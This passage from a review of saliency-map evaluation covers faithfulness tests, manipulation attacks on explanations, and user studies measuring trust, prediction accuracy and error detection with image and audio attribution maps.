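Other checks partly supported the occlusion maps. Removing patches in the order given by the maps produced deletion areas of 0.605 and 0.507 for the two classifiers, compared with 0.719 and 0.688 for a random order (lower is better). The maps therefore contain useful information about the classifiers, even though they hardly agree with integrated gradients.

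The researchers expected little evidence above 1,800 Hz because their preprocessing filter weakened those frequencies, but for normal sounds, 67.9% of the first classifier's positive occlusion scores fell there. When they trained a new classifier without these frequencies, its AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.967 before. Akbasli and Serin infer that the original classifier used these frequencies when they were available but did not need them. Alternatively, filling a nearly empty patch with the clip's median may have added a signal instead of removing one.

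### Predictions for feature-inversion masks

None of the randomisation or planted-evidence studies described in this section includes a feature-inversion mask. The closest result is the check on SEAMS described earlier, in which randomising all the weights greatly changed the masks. What follows is based on the methods' formulas, not on experiments.

Consider a mask that only has to reproduce the activations h(x) of one layer, as in the first stage of Du and colleagues' method. Nothing above that layer enters the search. The likely results are these:

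| Weights replaced | Mask from an early layer | Mask from a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only those above the late layer | no change | no change |
| All those above the early layer | no change | probably a large change |
| All weights in the network | some change, but areas of strong contrast probably stay | probably a large change |

The "no change" entries are certain if the search starts from the same point and uses no random steps. The lung-sound test reinitialised only the classification head, so it would have left a mask found this way unchanged, and the mask would have failed the test.

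The early-layer mask may stay similar when all the weights are random, because random filters still respond to edges and textures. Blurring a clear sky hardly changes their activations, while blurring a dog's fur changes them a lot, so the mask would keep the fur whether the network is trained or random. A trained late layer has learned to respond to only some patterns. Randomising it should remove that selectivity, although strong contrasts in the picture could still make the two masks somewhat similar.

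For Mishra and colleagues' spectrogram masks, the result would depend on whether the researchers trained a new decoder after randomising the detector. The old decoder would receive activations unlike any in its training, so the mask might change greatly, but only because the decoder no longer matched the detector. A new decoder could again learn to reproduce the loudest bins, provided the random layers preserved enough information about them. A fair test would need a new decoder for each randomised detector.

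The second stage of Du and colleagues' method uses the class probability, so randomising the final layers can change its mask. But the search also has a penalty that shrinks all the weights. If the random network gives the class almost the same low probability whatever the mask covers, the penalty may largely determine the mask. A changed mask would then show little about whether the method had found the network's evidence.

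A test with planted evidence would reveal more. In the task with paired photographs, a fine-tuned network might still have features for baboons from its earlier training. A mask that reproduced the network's features would keep both the baboon and the espresso, even if only the espresso affected the label. The second stage should give more weight to the espresso, and comparing the masks from the two stages would show how much the second corrects the first.

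### When someone manipulates the explanation

All these tests assume that nobody has altered the input to mislead the method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can make small changes to a picture to get both the classifier's answer and the explanation they want. For example, the map can look almost the same as the one for the original picture, so a person checking it sees nothing suspicious.

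The attack worked on four methods: the gradient map, class activation mapping (the forerunner of Grad-CAM), Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask, and Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. It also worked on a skin-lesion classifier. The attacker needed full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeds because an explanation captures only part of the classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can change the prediction and the map separately.

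This limits what we can conclude from Fong and Vedaldi's earlier success in using their masks to detect altered photographs. Those alterations were designed only to change the prediction, with no constraint on the masks. The same limit applies to Du and colleagues' altered photograph of a truck, which was not designed to mislead their mask.

An altered picture that distorts one type of explanation often does not distort another, so comparing several methods could help expose an attack. But the occlusion maps and integrated gradients for lung sounds differed without any attack, so treating every difference as a sign of one would raise many false alarms.

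## Experiments with people who use the maps

A map can pass every test described so far and still not help the person looking at it. Studies with human participants have measured three different things.

- Preference: whether people like a map, find it clear, or say that it makes them trust the classifier.
- Prediction: whether people who have studied the maps can tell what the classifier will do with a new input.
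- Task benefit: whether people do a job better with the map than without it, such as catching the classifier's mistakes.

If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow around them, people might give higher ratings to a map that outlines the bear, but only a map that highlights the snow would let them predict that the classifier will miss a polar bear standing on rock.

A useful explanation can reduce people's trust in a model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier before and after seeing explanations. The classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, and the explanations helped people detect this bias, which reduced their trust.

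### Ratings of clarity and trust

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studied the preferences of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. All the maps were plain gradient maps, but they came from three networks trained in different ways. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes. The third had adversarial training and an extra block that blurs its feature maps.

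Each student rated 60 maps, three for each of 20 small pictures. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three maps for the same picture side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand. The table lists the ratings alongside each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from the two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10.

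| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students placed more trust in the two networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Those networks withstand deliberate attacks far better, but a student could not learn that from a gradient map. The students' comments suggest they judged the maps by how they looked. They called the maps from ordinary training "too noisy" and praised the smoothest ones for matching the object better.

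Differences in faithfulness probably don't explain the ratings. In a masking test, the gradient maps scored 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, in the order of the table, and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on the clothing pictures. A designer can use such ratings to learn which display people find readable, but they are poor evidence that people have understood the network.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

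Colin and colleagues measured understanding directly. Participants first studied a series of pictures, each with the classifier's answer and a map. They then saw new pictures without maps and had to predict the classifier's answer, right or wrong. Leaving out the maps matters because a map can give away the answer. If a method coloured its maps red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict every answer from the colour without learning anything about how the classifier works.

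The score, called Utility, compares people who trained with maps with people who trained without them:

Utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

A Utility above 1 means that the maps helped. The final score combines participants' results from three sessions. For example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves averaged 82.5%, compared with 61.6% for people who had seen no maps, which gives a Utility of 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

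The study recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It had three scenarios, each with two possible answers:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relies on the background, such as snow or grass, and people have to discover this bias.
- Leaves: the classifier sorts leaves in a way that non-experts find hard to work out.
- ImageNet: the classifier gets half of the pictures wrong, and people have to understand when it fails.

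Each scenario had eight groups of 30 people. One group saw no maps, and six saw maps from different methods. The eighth, a control group, saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier. Nobody took part in more than one condition, so practice with one kind of map could not help with another.

| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
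| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Every real method helped people discover the background bias. Grad-CAM and occlusion, the two coarsest, helped most, perhaps because a large blob on the snow is easier to read than scattered dots. For leaves, the plain gradient map did as well as any other method, and the differences were small. The evidence in leaves may lie in fine details that a coarse map can't separate.

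No method helped on ImageNet. Grad-CAM had the lowest score, although it had been the most useful method for huskies and wolves. The task was hard even without maps, since people who trained without them averaged about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

The control maps lowered accuracy in two of the three scenarios and raised it slightly for leaves. In the last ImageNet session, the control group was 48.5% accurate, about the same as guessing. Irrelevant maps may distract people or lead them to a false rule, though with 30 people in a group some of these differences could be chance. For leaves, occlusion's score of 1.10 should be compared with the control's 1.02 as well as with 1, because even a map unrelated to the classifier may make people look more carefully.

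Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall. Grad-CAM has a slightly higher plain average across the three scores in the table, 1.11 against 1.09, so the top method depends on how one combines the scenarios.

They also found that none of the automatic faithfulness scores they tried predicted when maps would help people. The map's complexity and the difficulty of telling what the marked region contributed were better predictors of failure. A highlight along the edge of a leaf, for instance, could mean that the leaf's outline, colour or texture mattered. With only six methods, though, a weak correlation is hard to distinguish from none.

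In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly concludes that attribution maps are enough to reveal biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. He considers two possible explanations, that vision networks reason too differently from people for the maps to make sense, or that the maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. The second led him to methods that extract visual concepts from a network.

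### Recognising the object behind a heatmap

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), 200 people had to work backwards from a map. The maps came from models that connect pictures with text, such as CLIP, which turns a picture and a phrase into vectors and measures their similarity. A user can type "dog" and get a heatmap for that word.

These heatmaps often mark an object even when the word is wrong. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, the map for "sheep" may light up one of the animals. Bilgiç and colleagues trace the problem to overlap between the vectors for related words. Let θ be the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", both of length 1. If the method is linear in the text vector, then

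V_sheep = cos θ · V_dog + V_rest

where V_dog and V_sheep are the two maps, and V_rest comes from the part of the "sheep" vector that is unrelated to "dog". The average value of cos θ between the names of two ImageNet classes was 0.59, so more than half the strength of one map can leak into another. Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), removes the shared part of the word's vector before making the map.

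Each participant saw 30 heatmaps and one easy example as an attention check. Each heatmap was made for a word naming either one of two objects in the photograph or an object that was absent. Participants chose between the two objects and "none of them", then rated their confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated how well the heatmap helped them understand it, which was the study's measure of trust. The maps came from five methods, with and without OSP. These methods included Grad-CAM but not occlusion or learned masks.

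OSP raised all three measures. The statistical tests also allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. From an F statistic, one can calculate partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside:

partial η² = F · df₁ / (F · df₁ + df₂)

OSP explains about 7% of the variance in accuracy (partial η², calculated from F(1, 1,950) = 149.8), and the choice among the five methods explains about 15%. OSP explains only about 2% of the variance in confidence. People therefore became better at recognising the object without becoming much surer of their answers.

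This experiment tested both prediction and preference, but its prediction task differs from that of Colin and colleagues. Participants had to identify the word that produced the map, and never had to predict the model's behaviour on a new picture. A program that outlined whatever object the user named, without consulting CLIP, would have scored almost perfectly. The results show that OSP makes heatmaps easier to read, but they do not show whether people who read them understand CLIP any better.

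### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, measured task benefit. They showed people a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. One group received nothing else. Others also received one of four aids:

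- a Grad-CAM map;
- an extremal perturbation mask, made by adding up masks that cover 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the picture;
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object and makes no use of the ResNet-34;
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label, called nearest neighbours.

The researchers also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

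The results come from 320 people without special expertise. About half judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. After a short training, each person answered 30 scored questions and ten control questions that screened out careless participants. In each set of photographs, a third had the correct label, a third had a wrong label, and a third had a wrong label because of an adversarial alteration. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

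| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation mask | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, but people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. On dog images, people did significantly worse with the extremal perturbation mask or nearest neighbours than with confidence alone. A mask may keep a dog's ears and muzzle, but someone who doesn't know the breed can't tell whether those features match it.

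Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who always answered "no" would have been right about 67% of the time. Every dog group did worse. Participants could not know the proportion of wrong labels, and few classifiers are wrong so often, but the comparison shows how readily people accepted wrong labels.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are correct. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people shown heatmaps were right up to 88.77% of the time.

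All three heatmaps, including the prominent-object map, beat the rule by roughly 6 to 8 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object, without revealing anything about the network. The gain also disappears when wrong labels are common, possibly because a heatmap on the object encourages people to say "yes", which helps when the network is usually right. For dogs, the rule did better than people in the natural proportions too, by about 81% to 76%.

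In HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, participants saw four predictions for a picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions, but they were not distinct enough for people to tell which predictions were correct. Colin and colleagues criticize HIVE for simplifying some explanations to make the task easier, arguing that difficulty is one of the properties on which methods should be compared.

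Expertise may change the results, but there is little evidence. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, 11 AI experts found nearest neighbours significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. Saporta and colleagues compared maps with radiologists' outlines, which does not show whether seeing a map would help or mislead a doctor. Testing that would require comparing the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses with and without a map.

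Comparisons with hand-drawn boxes predicted task benefit no better than faithfulness scores had predicted Utility. A map can cover a dog perfectly without helping anyone decide its breed. Nguyen and colleagues found that the pointing game, the overlap with a box and the box localisation error all correlated poorly with how well people judged the labels.

### Matching the map to the question

Part of the trouble may be that the question a person has in mind differs from the one the map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions by the comparison they involve and by their level of detail. "Why husky?" calls for evidence in favour of a class, while "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" calls for evidence that separates two classes. "Why husky?" and "Why dog?" differ in level of detail.

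Most gradient methods can compare two classes if the user differentiates the difference between their scores, f_A − f_B, instead of a single class score. Suppose Grad-CAM uses one channel that responds to pointed ears and another that responds to a coat pattern. The averaged derivatives for "husky" are 0.8 for the ears and 0.5 for the coat, and those for "malamute", a similar breed, are 0.8 and 0.1. The ordinary map for "husky" gives the ears more weight than the coat. In the comparative map, the weights are 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the ears and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the coat, so only the coat remains.

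This could explain the poor results with dogs. People telling a husky from a malamute need to know what distinguishes the two breeds, but an ordinary Grad-CAM map also marks features the breeds share. The same problem may have hurt the performance of the ImageNet groups in Colin and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to choose between two classes.

This is still a hypothesis. Elisha and colleagues present their framework as aligned with human needs, but they tested it without participants, by masking pictures and measuring class scores. They also chose the questions themselves instead of collecting them from users. A direct test would be to repeat the dog experiment, giving one group ordinary maps and another group comparative maps.

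### Sounds a listener can use

For sound, Mishra and colleagues argued for contiguous regions in 2018, partly because people can listen to such regions, whereas an isolated bin would be a faint click or blip.

A mask made of scattered bins can still be turned into sound. A computer can multiply the spectrogram by the mask, add back the phase (the timing information that a spectrogram of strengths leaves out), and play the remaining bins together. But when isolated bins switch on and off, the result often contains short, watery tones that were not in the recording. A listener may hear these tones more clearly than the evidence the mask is meant to preserve.

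*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), by Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, includes a study in which listeners, on average, preferred the results of its method to those of competing methods. The method trains a decoder on the classifier's internal features, much as Mishra and colleagues did, but this decoder produces a mask directly. Training rewards the decoder when the classifier is confident about the sound that remains and unsure about the sound removed.

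That supports the idea that people value explanations they can listen to. It is weaker evidence for solid regions over scattered bins, because the study compared complete methods, which differ in much more than mask shape. The study also measured preference, and listeners may favour a clean recording of a dog's bark over a muffled one even if the classifier relied on something else in the clip, just as Bhusal and colleagues' students favoured maps that matched the object.

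Testing the 2018 argument would require masks that differ only in shape. One group of listeners could hear explanations made of solid blocks, and another could hear explanations with the same number of bins in any arrangement. Both groups would predict the classifier's labels for new recordings. If the blocks led to better predictions, they would have an advantage beyond sounding pleasant. They could also lead to worse predictions, since a block wide enough to hear may include sounds that the classifier ignored.

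### Feature-inversion masks and users

None of the experiments described here gave people the feature-inversion masks proposed in 2018. Advocates claimed at the time that the masks would build trust, but had no user study to support this. Even if the masks do build trust, the ratings by graduate students suggest that this would be a weak reason to use them, since people tend to like a smooth mask over a whole object.

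The first stage of Du and colleagues' method finds the main object in a photograph about as well as some programs built for that purpose. If people judged labels better with these masks, the improvement might come entirely from seeing the object stand out. To rule this out, a study would need a group that sees a prominent-object map, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

The huskies and wolves would make a more revealing test. As with the polar bear, a first-stage mask might cover the animal even though the classifier relies on the background. People trained with these masks would look for differences between the animals, and might predict the classifier's answers less accurately than people who saw no masks. Second-stage masks should give the snow more weight and so improve people's predictions. Comparing people trained with first-stage masks to people trained with second-stage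 masks would measure how much the second stage helps someone who has only the mask as a guide.
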